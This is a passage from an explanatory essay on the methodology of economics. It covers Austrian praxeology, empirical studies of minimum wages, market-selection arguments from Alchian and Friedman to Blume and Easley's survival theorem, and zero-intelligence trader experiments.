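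The critique also argues that the informative version of the axiom is false, because people often pursue goals without being aware of them. Some of its evidence is shaky, including a 1996 paper best known for an experiment in which students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, found no such effect when they repeated the experiment with automatic timing. But the argument doesn't depend on that experiment, since much everyday behavior is plainly habitual.

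Defenders of the axiom argue that denying it is itself an action. According to the critique, a purposeful denial shows only that one piece of behavior had a purpose, and an AI system can produce an argument against the axiom without having any purposes. The second point rests on a disputed view of AI, but the first is enough to answer the defenders' argument.

Austrians have answered in several ways. Mises held that impulsive and neurotic behavior also aims at ends, whether or not the person knows where the impulse came from. This widens the meaning of "purposeful" so far that critics ask whether ants act too. López and Esfeld (2025), in *The Social Sciences and the A Priori*, argue that empirical methods can't identify actions, because we have to interpret behavior as intentional before we can study it as action. They may be right, but we can still be mistaken when we interpret behavior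 as intentional. Rothbard's followers accept the label "extreme apriorism" and maintain that the axiom is informative and certain.

In *Austrian economics without extreme apriorism* (2019), the philosopher Alexander Linsbichler suggests a different defense. He accepts that the axiom is true by definition and rules out no observable event. He compares adopting it to deciding to keep "all swans are white" true whatever happens. If somebody finds a black bird that otherwise looks like a swan, we can change the definition of "swan" so that the bird doesn't count. Other definitions are possible, and the reason to prefer one is that it proves useful. On this view, praxeology is a vocabulary for describing what people do in terms of goals, means and beliefs.

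This is the most defensible version of praxeology, and it is close to what Friedman called the language of a theory, which serves as a filing system. It answers the charge of dogmatism but gives up Mises's claim to knowledge of the world that is certain. It also weakens the complaint that nothing could refute the theory, since that is a serious fault in a forecast but not in a vocabulary. Some arguments about AI risk face the same complaint.

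Linsbichler (2024), in *What Rothbard could have done but did not do*, gives the axiom a more modest reading, that human beings, and only human beings, at least sometimes behave purposefully. The argument from denial supports the claim that people sometimes act, but we still have to find out when they do and what they want. Mises thought we do this through "thymology," his name for the fallible, everyday skill of understanding other people's wishes and beliefs. Linsbichler illustrates the need for this skill with an example from Hausman. Romeo drank poison when he could have eloped with Juliet, and anyone who ignored his belief that she was dead would conclude that he preferred dying to eloping.

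### The minimum wage

One law that Hoppe thinks logic can establish is that a minimum wage above the existing market wage causes involuntary unemployment. The argument uses the same theory of hiring that Lester attacked. If the minimum is $15 an hour, an employer has no reason to hire someone who would add only $13 an hour to revenue. With the usual clause, "other things equal," the law therefore predicts fewer jobs than there would be without the minimum wage.

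Some of the premises in this argument have nothing to do with the action axiom. One is that the employer can hire as many workers as she likes at the going wage. Suppose a café is the only employer in a small town. One person will work there for $10 an hour and a second for $12, but the owner has to pay them both the same. The first worker adds $20 an hour to her revenue and the second adds $13.

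| Minimum wage | Hourly profit with one worker | Hourly profit with two workers | She hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 − $10 = $10 | $33 − $24 = $9 | One |
| $12 | $20 − $12 = $8 | $33 − $24 = $9 | Two |
| $14 | $20 − $14 = $6 | $33 − $28 = $5 | One |

Without a minimum wage, hiring a second worker would cost the owner $14 an hour, because she would also have to give the first a $2 raise. A minimum of $12 forces her to pay that raise anyway, so the second worker adds only $12 to her costs and is worth hiring. If the minimum rises to $14, she lets him go. Economists call an employer in her position a monopsonist. Everyone in the example acts for a purpose, yet a minimum wage above the market wage can either raise or lower employment. An Austrian may reply that a second café would soon open and compete for staff, but that is a prediction about a particular town.

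Komendarczyk and colleagues describe the law more narrowly, as a claim about workers whose productivity is below the minimum wage. This version fits the café, where the second worker loses his job only when the minimum exceeds the $13 he adds. But it doesn't specify how many workers are in that position, and the number may change if employers raise prices or reorganize the work.

The most famous study of the question, Card and Krueger's *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), compared New Jersey with neighboring Pennsylvania. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while Pennsylvania's stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the increase and again late in the year. They counted each part-time worker as half a full-time one.

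| Average full-time-equivalent staff per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

Compared with Pennsylvania, New Jersey gained about 2.8 jobs per restaurant, with a standard error of about 1.4. Most of this difference comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on whether employment in New Jersey would have fallen similarly without the new law. David Neumark and William Wascher later collected payroll records from restaurants in both states. In a comment published in 2000, they reported that employment in New Jersey had fallen by roughly 4% relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied with government data that showed little or no effect.

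*The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz and colleagues, 2019) covers 138 state-level increases between 1979 and 2016, rather than a single pair of states, and counts the jobs at each level of pay. When the minimum rises, jobs below it disappear. If employers have kept the workers and raised their pay, about as many extra jobs should appear at the new minimum or slightly above it. Over the five years after an increase, the missing jobs came to 1.8% of total pre-increase employment and the extra jobs to 2.1%. Affected workers earned 6.8% more on average. Their employment rose by 2.8%, but with a standard error of 2.9 points, so the data are compatible with a small loss. The study found some evidence of job losses in industries such as manufacturing, where firms compete with producers elsewhere and can't easily pass on higher costs.

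Other careful studies find more widespread losses. *Minimum-Wage Increases and Low-Wage Employment* (Jardim et al., 2022) followed individual workers in Seattle, where the minimum wage rose to as much as $13 in 2016. These workers were as likely to stay employed as similar workers elsewhere in the state, but they worked fewer hours, and employers hired fewer newcomers into low-wage jobs. In April 2024, California set a $20 minimum for large fast-food chains. *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer, 2025) found that fast-food employment there fell 2.7% relative to the rest of the country in the year to September 2024, with a median estimate of 18,000 jobs lost. *Sectoral Wage-Setting in California* (Reich and Sosinskiy, 2024) had found no job losses in the law's first months, and a rise in menu prices of about 3.7%.

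Surveys of this literature emphasize different results but largely agree. Neumark and Shirley (2022), in *Myth or Measurement*, found that about 79% of the preferred estimates of the effect on employment in American studies were negative, as the Austrians would expect. The typical effect is small, however. In the median estimate from the 72 published studies that Dube and Zipperer (2024) reviewed in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, a minimum wage that raises the affected workers' pay by 10% reduces their employment by 1.3%. The effect also varies with the place, the industry and the level of the minimum.

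### What the "other things equal" clause costs

An Austrian can accept all these numbers without giving up the economic law. If employment in New Jersey held up, perhaps demand for hamburgers was growing there and would have created even more jobs without the minimum-wage increase. Komendarczyk and colleagues argue that if a study fails to detect unemployment among workers whose productivity is below the minimum wage, the study is flawed and the law still holds.

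Suspicion of a surprising result can be healthy. Neumark and Wascher had good reason to check the New Jersey survey, and the payroll records did show a different result. But they had to collect those records, because no deduction from the action axiom could show whether the telephone survey had miscounted restaurant staff. Economists can also check a specific excuse, such as growing demand for hamburgers in New Jersey, by looking at sales or comparing the state with others where demand grew at the same rate. If the excuse is only that *something* must have differed, they have nothing to check, which was Hutchison's complaint.

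The clause also makes the law less useful for prediction. A legislator choosing between $12 and $20 wants to know how many people will lose jobs or hours, who they are, and how soon it will happen. From the deduced law, she can conclude only that employment will be lower than it otherwise would have been, whichever figure she chooses. In a town like the one with the single café, even that conclusion may be wrong. To do better, she needs data to estimate how much workers add to revenue, how easily employers can raise prices, and how much power employers have over wages.

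Mises partly accepted this division of labor. He regarded the premise that people find work unpleasant as a fact of experience, and he thought that any forecast needed thymology as well as theory. Linsbichler makes the consequence explicit. If h₁ and h₂ are additional premises about the world, t is a statement about what the people involved want and believe, and x is the predicted result, then the most that an economist can establish a priori is

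(h₁ and h₂ and t) → x.

The result x is only as certain as the premises in the brackets. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem holds exactly for right triangles on a flat surface, and no measurement could refute it. But it fails on a globe, where a triangle can have three right angles. A surveyor who uses the theorem therefore needs to check that the ground is close enough to flat, though she doesn't need to test the proof.

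## The selection view: competition removes those who do not maximize

The rational-agent model could predict well even if no owner reasons as it assumes, provided that competition removes firms that make bad decisions. A workshop that sets prices by marking up its full costs may earn less than a rival that happens to charge the most profitable price. If the workshop then closes and the rival expands, prices in the trade will move toward the model's prediction. Economists use the term market selection for this process, in which firms or traders that do badly lose money and drop out. Friedman relied on it in his 1953 essay, citing a 1950 paper by the economist Armen Alchian.

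### Alchian's argument

Alchian was responding to the dispute between Lester and Machlup over whether businessmen calculate marginal cost. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) quotes Alchian's later remark that both men had taken "irrelevant positions".

Alchian began *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) with the point that an owner who can't foresee the future can't simply choose the action with the highest profit, because each action has a range of possible profits and the ranges overlap. Suppose one price would bring the chair maker between $300 and $1,200 a week, and another between $500 and $800. She may prefer one range to the other, but neither is the maximum. Expected utility theory gives her a way to choose, but she is then maximizing utility, not profit.

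Alchian argued that a firm survives if it makes some profit, even if it doesn't make the highest possible profit or aim at profit at all. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with gas stations on only one of them. An economist who knows which road has the stations can predict where people will still be driving after the others run out of gas, without knowing anything about the drivers' reasons. If the gas supply moves to another road, the drivers stranded there can start again, and the traffic shifts even though no driver has changed roads.

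He applied the same reasoning to Lester's surveys. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labor per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labor, as the theory of hiring predicts, even if every answer was true.

Survival can also be a matter of luck. In an example that Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so about a hundred people would have stayed ahead for a decade by chance. The fact that a firm has survived for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started with it.

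Alchian thought that owners imitate and experiment rather than act at random. They copy firms that have done well, and he suggested that conventional markups began this way. He doubted that experiments would lead them to the best policy. An owner who makes small improvements can get stuck at a policy that is only better than similar ones, like a nearsighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock and never reaches the top of the pile. And if conditions keep changing, an owner can't tell whether her new price or something else raised her profits. He warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on the best response to a change.

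### Friedman's stronger claim

Friedman argued that natural selection helps to validate the hypothesis that firms maximize profit. He thought a firm would prosper and expand if it acted as a well-informed maximizer would, even if "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot" guided its behavior. If it did not act that way, it would lose resources, and only money from outside could keep it going.

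Alchian compared a firm with its actual competitors, while Friedman compared it with the best possible firm. The chair workshop earns most by charging $90, and earns more at $105 than at $80. Suppose every workshop in the region is in the same position, charges either $80 or $105, and makes money. We can predict from Alchian's argument that the $105 workshops will grow faster. We would predict from Friedman's that workshops charge $90, although none of them does.

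Economists often call the stronger claim "the Alchian thesis". Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, objects that Alchian carefully rejected it and that economists took Friedman's account of him at face value. Alchian's text supports Kay. Alchian calls profit maximization a far more extreme objective than making some profit, and says that treating the two as equivalent under perfect competition takes "a very implausible assumption". But he also thought economists could still use marginal analysis to predict which kinds of firm would do better after a change. Levallois notes that both evolutionary economists and defenders of maximization claim Alchian as their own. He attributes this to the fact that Alchian's argument is statistical, so it concerns a population of firms and does not specify how each firm behaves.

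The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised a different objection to Friedman in 1957 (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*). He argued that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should assume selection itself, because selection leads to profit maximization only in certain circumstances.

### What selection needs

Sidney Winter tried to identify those circumstances in his Yale dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He later recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that he had built simple models of an industry under selection and found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

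For selection to work, successful firms must keep doing what made them successful. If owners drew a new price at random every week, last week's winners would have more money but no better chance of charging $90 this week. So "random chance" can play the part Friedman gave it only if firms stick to the routines they happened upon or other firms copy them. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) compares these routines to genes, and firms to the organisms that carry them. The comparison is loose, because people copy a routine by watching others and may copy it badly.

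The best rule also has to be in use somewhere, since selection can't spread a price that nobody has tried. Competition has to be strong enough for firms with mediocre rules to lose market share, which researchers can check with field studies. A workshop with no rival within fifty miles might charge $105 for decades. And conditions have to stay the same for long enough. If the best price changes every year, and a bad price takes ten years to bankrupt a workshop, many of the survivors will be suited to conditions that no longer exist.

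Even in a stable market, luck can outweigh skill. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend partly on skill and partly on luck that is occasionally extreme and carries over from one period to the next. Over time, the very best results come increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

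Friedman may still be right about some industries. In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971), Winter himself proved that selection can produce competitive results when firms follow simple decision rules. He objected that economists invoked selection without checking its conditions. In *Competition and Selection* (1987), he called the selection argument an informal "crutch" for theories based on optimization.

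Winter and the economist Richard Nelson later built a theory in which selection is part of the model. They drew on researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who had watched large firms make decisions and found that the firms set prices and output by standard operating procedures rather than working out the best choice each time. The Carnegie group had said little about whole industries. Winter's early models did cover them, but he had chosen the firms' rules mostly for mathematical convenience.

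Nelson and Winter's book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) combined the two approaches. In their theory, each firm has capabilities and decision rules and searches for better ones, and the most profitable firms tend to drive out the others. Nelson and Winter used simulations to follow an industry over time, including its response to changes in the prices of labor and other inputs. If wages rise, an industry may come to use less labor because firms already have rules for cutting labor when wages rise, because they look for labor-saving methods, or because firms that already use less labor expand. Such a model can show how long the change takes, which Friedman's as-if model leaves out. Dosi and Winter (2000), in *Interpreting Economic Change*, call the as-if model a "daring" conjecture about where an unspecified process would end up. But the evolutionary theory needs much more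 information, because routines differ from one industry to the next.

### A theorem about traders

Financial markets look like a better case for Friedman, because each trader's loss is another's gain. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved a theorem about which traders survive.

The theorem assumes complete markets, meaning traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible event at every date. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can then bet against it. The simplest claims, called Arrow securities, pay $1 if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. For a coin toss, one claim on heads and one on tails are enough to make the market complete.

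The theorem also assumes that all traders maximize expected utility according to their own beliefs, and that the total available for consumption stays between fixed limits. Under these assumptions, whether a trader survives in the long run depends only on her patience and the accuracy of her beliefs, not on her attitude to risk. Her patience is her discount factor β, the weight she gives to utility one period from now compared with utility today.

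For repeated events with fixed probabilities, such as coin tosses, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

survival index = log β − [p₁ log(p₁/b₁) + p₂ log(p₂/b₂) + …]

Here p₁, p₂, … are the true probabilities of the outcomes, b₁, b₂, … are the trader's beliefs about them, and the logarithms are natural. The part in brackets, called relative entropy, is zero if her beliefs are correct and positive if they are not. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes, meaning her consumption shrinks toward zero.

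Every trader in the theorem maximizes expected utility from the start, so the theorem is only about which maximizers survive and can't show that maximizers drive out everyone else.

### Two traders and a coin

Suppose Anna and Ben bet on a fair coin. Anna believes the chance of heads is 0.5, and Ben believes it is 0.6. Both have logarithmic utility, u(c) = log c, so each saves a fraction β of their wealth every round and divides the savings between claims on heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs.

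Suppose at first that they are equally patient and each has $100 to invest. The price of a claim is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so the heads claim costs 55 cents and the tails claim 45 cents.

| | Spends on heads | Spends on tails | Has after heads | Has after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (believes 0.5) | $50 | $50 | $90.91 | $111.11 |
| Ben (believes 0.6) | $60 | $40 | $109.09 | $88.89 |

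Heads multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Anna's by 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.8. These factors stay the same in every round, whatever the prices. One head and one tail together multiply his relative wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it shrinks by about 2% a round on average. In logarithms,

½ log 1.2 + ½ log 0.8 ≈ −0.0204.

Since log 1,000 is about 6.91, Ben's relative wealth falls to a thousandth after about 6.91 / 0.0204 ≈ 340 rounds. As his share falls, the price of the heads claim drifts from 55 cents to the correct 50.

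The process is slow and noisy. After 340 rounds, Ben still has roughly a 3% chance of being ahead. He sees no reason to change his strategy, because his own beliefs imply that he should be gaining on Anna by 2% a round.

Now let Ben be more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98 against Anna's 0.95.

| | log β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
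| Ben | −0.0202 | 0.0204 | −0.0406 |

Ben's index is higher, so he survives and selection removes Anna, even though her beliefs are correct. She consumes 5% of her wealth each round and he consumes only 2%. His saving raises his wealth relative to hers by about 3.2% a round and his bad bets reduce it by 2%, so his net gain is about 1.1%. After roughly 650 rounds, Anna has a thousandth of his wealth, and the heads claim on a fair coin costs almost 60 cents, which is too high.

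Blume and Easley show that when traders like these are equally patient, their wealth shares change exactly as a statistician's probabilities would if she applied Bayes' rule to the traders' theories of the coin. But if no trader has the right theory, the price comes to reflect the least inaccurate one.

Comparing traders two at a time can mislead when a market has more than two. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari 2013) addressed this problem with the 2006 paper. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari 2017) gives the example of a third trader who copies whichever of two equally inaccurate traders is ahead. The lead keeps changing, and the copier always switches a little late. His small losses eventually ruin him, even without trading fees, although one of the 2006 paper's conditions implies that he will take over the market. Alchian expected firms to imitate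 success, and this example shows that imitation can be a losing strategy.

### Where the theorem fails

If markets are incomplete, traders can't make some of the bets they want to make. Blume and Easley (2008) construct an example with a single asset that doubles its buyers' money each period. One buyer knows this, and another always expects his money to triple. Their utility functions lead them to save more when they expect a higher return, so the optimist saves more and grows richer. The accurate buyer would like to bet against his forecast, but nobody sells a claim that would let her. Her share of their combined wealth starts at half, falls to about 2.5% after nine periods and continues toward zero. In a more complicated version, adding the missing claims reverses the result and the optimist vanishes.

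The theorem can also fail in complete markets. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that markets eliminate inaccurate forecasters if either total endowments or relative risk aversion stays within limits. (Relative risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes gambling with a given fraction of her wealth.) Otherwise, survival depends on the size of a trader's forecast errors relative to attitudes to risk. They also distinguish survival from influence on prices, which depends on how much the inaccurate forecasters' share of consumption fluctuates, not on how large it is.

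Limits on risk aversion are not enough if the economy grows and traders have different utility functions. Suppose Anna and Ben are again equally patient, but Anna's utility is −1/c, which levels off faster than Ben's log c as consumption rises. In a growing economy both can expect to consume more later, when extra consumption would add less to Anna's utility than to Ben's, so she has less reason to save. By Blume and Easley's formula, Ben takes over once growth exceeds about 2% a round, the rate at which his bad bets reduce his wealth.

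### Noise traders

A noise trader trades on worthless information as if it were good. In two papers from 1990 and 1991, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that such traders can prosper. Some underestimate risk, so they take more of it and earn higher average returns.

Blume and Easley accept that this can happen but deny that average returns decide who survives. A biased coin illustrates their reasoning. It lands heads 60% of the time, and each dollar bet on the correct side pays $2. Two people bet all their savings every round, dividing the money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs.

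| Believed chance of heads | Heads multiplies savings by | Tails multiplies savings by | Average return per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 1.2 | 0.8 | +4% | +2% |
| 0.9 (overconfident) | 1.8 | 0.2 | +16% | −25% |

The overconfident bettor has the higher average return because a few lucky runs make him enormously rich. In nearly every other case he ends up with almost nothing.

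De Long and his co-authors replied that each noise trader may be likely to fail, but the lucky few could grow rich enough to increase the whole group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley show that in a model like this one, the argument works only if there are infinitely many noise traders. In any finite group, the lucky ones eventually lose too and the group's share goes to zero, though a large group can stay ahead for many rounds before that happens. The 1990 model fixed the number of noise traders, so it can't show that they survive, but it may suit a market in which newcomers keep replacing those who have lost their money. Blume and Easley think the simplest case for the survival of noise traders is that incomplete markets may prevent informed traders from betting against them.

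### Selection without maximizers

In a market or in AI training, selection favors whatever behavior the environment rewards, and it works faster when the reward is larger. The rewarded behavior need not be expected-utility maximization. In a 1992 paper, Blume and Easley modeled traders who follow fixed rules for saving and betting, without assuming that they maximize anything. If one rule always has the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, the trader who uses it ends up with all the wealth. One such rule is to save at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and to bet in proportion to the true probabilities.

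A patient trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs would follow this rule, but so would someone who had learned it by rote. A trader with correct beliefs and a different utility function may rationally choose a rule under which her wealth grows more slowly. She can then lose everything to someone whose rule fits no rational preferences.

Selection can also remove agents who violate expected utility theory. The economist Scott Condie studied traders who dislike unknown odds and judge each investment by the worst probabilities they consider possible. In complete markets where the economy as a whole faces risk, these traders vanish if they compete with expected-utility maximizers who have correct beliefs, provided that the true probabilities lie well inside the range these traders consider possible. Without that overall risk, they can survive, but they don't affect prices in the long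 run.

Among firms, competition can instead remove those that maximize. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner proved that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends, counting later dividends for less, is practically certain to fail eventually. Paying out its earnings leaves it with less cash to get through a bad run. Firms with other policies, such as keeping more cash, have some chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the old firms in the industry will eventually be ones that did not maximize profit.

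## The institutional view: market rules can produce rational outcomes from random traders

Market selection takes time because badly run firms have to lose money before they disappear. Some market patterns appear without it, even if everyone chooses at random and nobody drops out. On the institutional view, much of the order in a market comes from its rules and from limits on what people can afford, and comparatively little comes from their reasoning.

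### Random shoppers

Economists usually derive the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, by assuming that shoppers maximize utility. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, Gary Becker (1962) derived it by assuming that shoppers choose without regard to preferences. Each shopper is equally likely to pick any point on her budget line, the set of baskets that cost exactly the money she has.

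Suppose each shopper has $40 to spend on apples and bananas, which cost $2 each. She can buy any mixture of 20 pieces of fruit, so a large crowd of random shoppers will average 10 apples and 10 bananas, the midpoint of the line. In general, if I is income and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, the average purchases are

I/(2p₁) of the first good and I/(2p₂) of the second.

If apples go up to $4, the average falls to 5 apples, partly because the shoppers are now poorer. Economists often remove this effect by giving each shopper just enough extra money to buy the old average basket, which here raises her budget to $60.

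| | Money | Most apples she can buy | Average apples | Average bananas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples at $2 | $40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Apples at $4 | $40 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Apples at $4, with compensation | $60 | 15 | 7.5 | 15 |

The average still falls, from 10 apples to 7.5, because the budget line has pivoted around its old midpoint and now contains fewer baskets with many apples. But with compensation, about three in eight of these random shoppers would buy more apples after the price rise than before it.

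Becker also considered shoppers who, out of habit, buy the same basket as last time whenever they can. After the compensated price rise, anyone who used to buy 10 apples or fewer still buys the same basket, but the others can no longer afford theirs. Those others used to average 15 apples, and 15 is now the most anyone can buy, so their average has to fall unless they all spend all their money on apples.

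Becker concluded that the main evidence for treating households as if they were rational would equally justify treating them as if they were irrational. This is a problem for Friedman's test because the law of demand, one of the most successful predictions in economics, holds under both hypotheses and so can't be used to choose between them. Researchers need to look at individual choices, and some have done so with Becker's random shopper as the rival hypothesis. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six such experiments.

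The argument also takes prices as given. Israel Kirzner, a former student of Mises, replied in 1962 that a market can't reach equilibrium if everyone accepts the going price. In Econlib's summary, at least some people must be acting purposefully. To answer him, someone would have to put random traders in a market where they set the prices themselves.

### Gode and Sunder's experiment

Shyam Sunder came to study random traders more or less by accident. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computerized trading, he started a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023), he recalls that his students first traded by keyboard and then wrote programs to trade for them. They found this hard and asked to compete against a program of his. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote one that quoted random prices, a strategy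 that took a single line of code.

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) uses programs that make random bids or offers to see what a market's rules achieve without clever traders. The market was a double auction, in which any buyer can bid and any seller can name an asking price at any time. A new bid has to beat the highest so far, and a new asking price has to undercut the lowest. When a bid and an asking price meet or cross, the two traders exchange one unit at whichever price came first. The trade cancels all other quotes, and the bidding starts again.

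The goods had no value of their own, so the experimenters gave each buyer a private list of what successive units were worth to her. Her profit on a unit was this value minus the price she paid. Each seller had a private list of costs. In one session, a seller's first unit cost her $34 and her second $46. Economists call these assigned values and costs "induced". Because the experimenters knew all the lists, they could calculate the competitive equilibrium, the price at which buyers want to buy exactly as many units as sellers want to sell. In that session it was between $82 and $86, though no trader had the information to calculate it.

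*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes three versions of the market, which Gode and Sunder ran under five patterns of supply and demand. Each market had twelve traders. The human traders were business students. They had four minutes per session, and the programs had 30 seconds. Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total gain possible.

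| Traders | How they choose a price | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Students | However they like | About 99% |
| Random, with a ban on losses | Buyers pick any price up to their value, and sellers any price from their cost up to 200 | About 99% |
| Random, without the ban | Any price from 1 to 200 | About 90% or less |

Without the ban, prices jumped around without settling. With it, they still varied more than the students' prices, but they moved toward the equilibrium during each session. Gode and Sunder suspected a mistake and spent months looking for one, but none of the many bugs they found changed the results. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

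### A market with six traders

A smaller market makes this easier to see. Three buyers each want one unit, which they value at 10, 8 and 4. Three sellers each have one unit to sell, at costs of 2, 5 and 9. At any price between 5 and 8, the buyers at 10 and 8 will buy from the sellers at 2 and 5, and the other two traders will stay out. The total gain is then (10 + 8) − (2 + 5) = 11, the most this market can produce. The prices don't affect the total, because whatever a buyer pays, a seller receives.

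If nothing prevents losses, the buyer at 4 may buy from the seller at 9, which destroys 5. If time runs out after that one trade, the total gain is −5. If trading continues until everyone has traded, the total gain is 22 − 16 = 6, no matter who trades with whom.

A ban on losses leaves six of the nine possible pairings, and none of them can reduce the total. If trading continues until no profitable pairing is left, it can end in five ways.

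| Who trades (buyer's value with seller's cost) | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 10 with 2, and 8 with 5 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| 10 with 5, and 8 with 2 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| 10 with 9, and 8 with 2 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| 10 with 5, and 4 with 2 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| 10 with 9, 8 with 5, and 4 with 2 | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 |

In the last row everyone makes a profit, but the total profit is only 6. The buyer at 4 took a cheap unit that was worth more to someone else, and the seller at 9 sold a unit that another seller could have supplied for less. So the ban alone guarantees no more total profit than traders would make without it if they traded every unit.

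The random prices make these bad pairings unlikely. Suppose a buyer with value v meets a seller with cost c. She bids anything from 0 to v, he asks anything from c to 10, and they trade if her bid is at least as high as his price. When v is greater than c, the chance that they trade is

(v − c)² / [2v(10 − c)].

This comes to 40% for the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, but about 6% for the buyer at 4 and the same seller, and 5% for the buyer at 10 and the seller at 9. If random pairs keep meeting until no profitable trade is left, the total is 11 about 80% of the time, 7 about 14%, and 6 about 6%. The average is 10.1, or 92% of the maximum. If every profitable pairing were equally likely, the average would be 8.2. Traders who ignore the total gain still end up near the maximum because those with the most to gain quote the most attractive prices.

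A double auction should sort traders better than random meetings do, since only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count. Gode and Sunder later studied a market with many traders in which only one buyer and one seller ought to trade. According to Sunder, expected efficiency could be as low as 50% if everyone quoted only once, but further rounds raised this minimum to 81%. The minimum is fairly high because the buyers most likely to outbid the rightful one value the good almost as much as he does, so little is lost when one of them gets it. More is lost if the good goes to a buyer who values it very little, but she rarely makes the highest bid.

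### Do the prices converge?

Random traders' prices come close to equilibrium in a weaker sense than people's do, because they vary more within a trading period. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (Gjerstad and Shachat, 2021) reports a median standard deviation of 8.53 for random traders who obeyed the ban and 1.70 for people who had already traded for five periods. The figure was 1.74 for a program that learned from which quotes other traders had accepted.

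The narrowing that Gode and Sunder observed has a mechanical cause. In the small market, if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 2, their price can be anything from 2 to 10. Once they have left, the only profitable trade is between the buyer at 8 and the seller at 5, so the next price must fall in the equilibrium range. When all six traders return for a new period, the first price can again be anything from 2 to 10.

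*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) describes a market without this narrowing. Whenever a trader used up a value or cost, the experimenters gave it to another trader, so supply and demand never shrank. Prices among human traders, who weren't told about this recycling, still converged to the equilibrium, but prices among random traders did not. The students in the original experiment had therefore been doing something the programs could not, even though the two groups' markets were equally efficient.

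*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that even the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose ten sellers can each supply a unit at a cost of $50, and five buyers each want one and value it at $100. Five sellers will be left without a buyer, so competition among sellers should push the price down to $50. Random traders never trade below $50 and almost always trade above it, so their average price must be too high. If they meet in random pairs and each side is equally likely to quote first, the average is $75. Efficiency is still 100%, because any five trades produce the maximum total gain of $250.

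Cliff and Bruten gave their own traders a simple form of learning and called them "zero-intelligence-plus". In similar markets, these traders came significantly closer to the human data. Getting prices right therefore takes some learning ability, but apparently not much.

### Does the ban belong to the market or the trader?

Gode and Sunder regarded the ban on losses as part of the market and called it "market discipline", because a trader who made losses would be unable to settle her accounts. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that this confuses what a buyer can pay with what the good is worth to her. A buyer who values a unit at 4 may have 20 to spend. The market's organizers have good reason to stop her from bidding 21, but they can't stop her from bidding 9, because they don't know her value, so she has to refuse prices above 4 herself.

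Economists call this individual rationality, which means taking part only in trades that leave you no worse off. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) similarly places these traders somewhere between optimization and a total lack of intelligence. An experiment in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) supports this reading. Random traders swapped two goods, but only in ways that raised their own utility. They reached allocations that no further swap could improve for both sides, near the competitive equilibrium but not at it. No ordinary market rule could have screened those swaps, because it would need access to each trader's utility function.

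The critics are right that the ban on losing trades comes from the traders' own judgment. A trader's budget would enforce it only slowly, through market selection, as her losses used up her money. But a person who knows what a thing is worth to her and won't pay more is still far from maximizing her profit. Sunder now assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses" and still considers this an extremely weak form of self-interest. So a more modest version of the 1993 result survives, in which good market rules can produce rational outcomes from otherwise random traders, but only if those traders have the sense to avoid losses.

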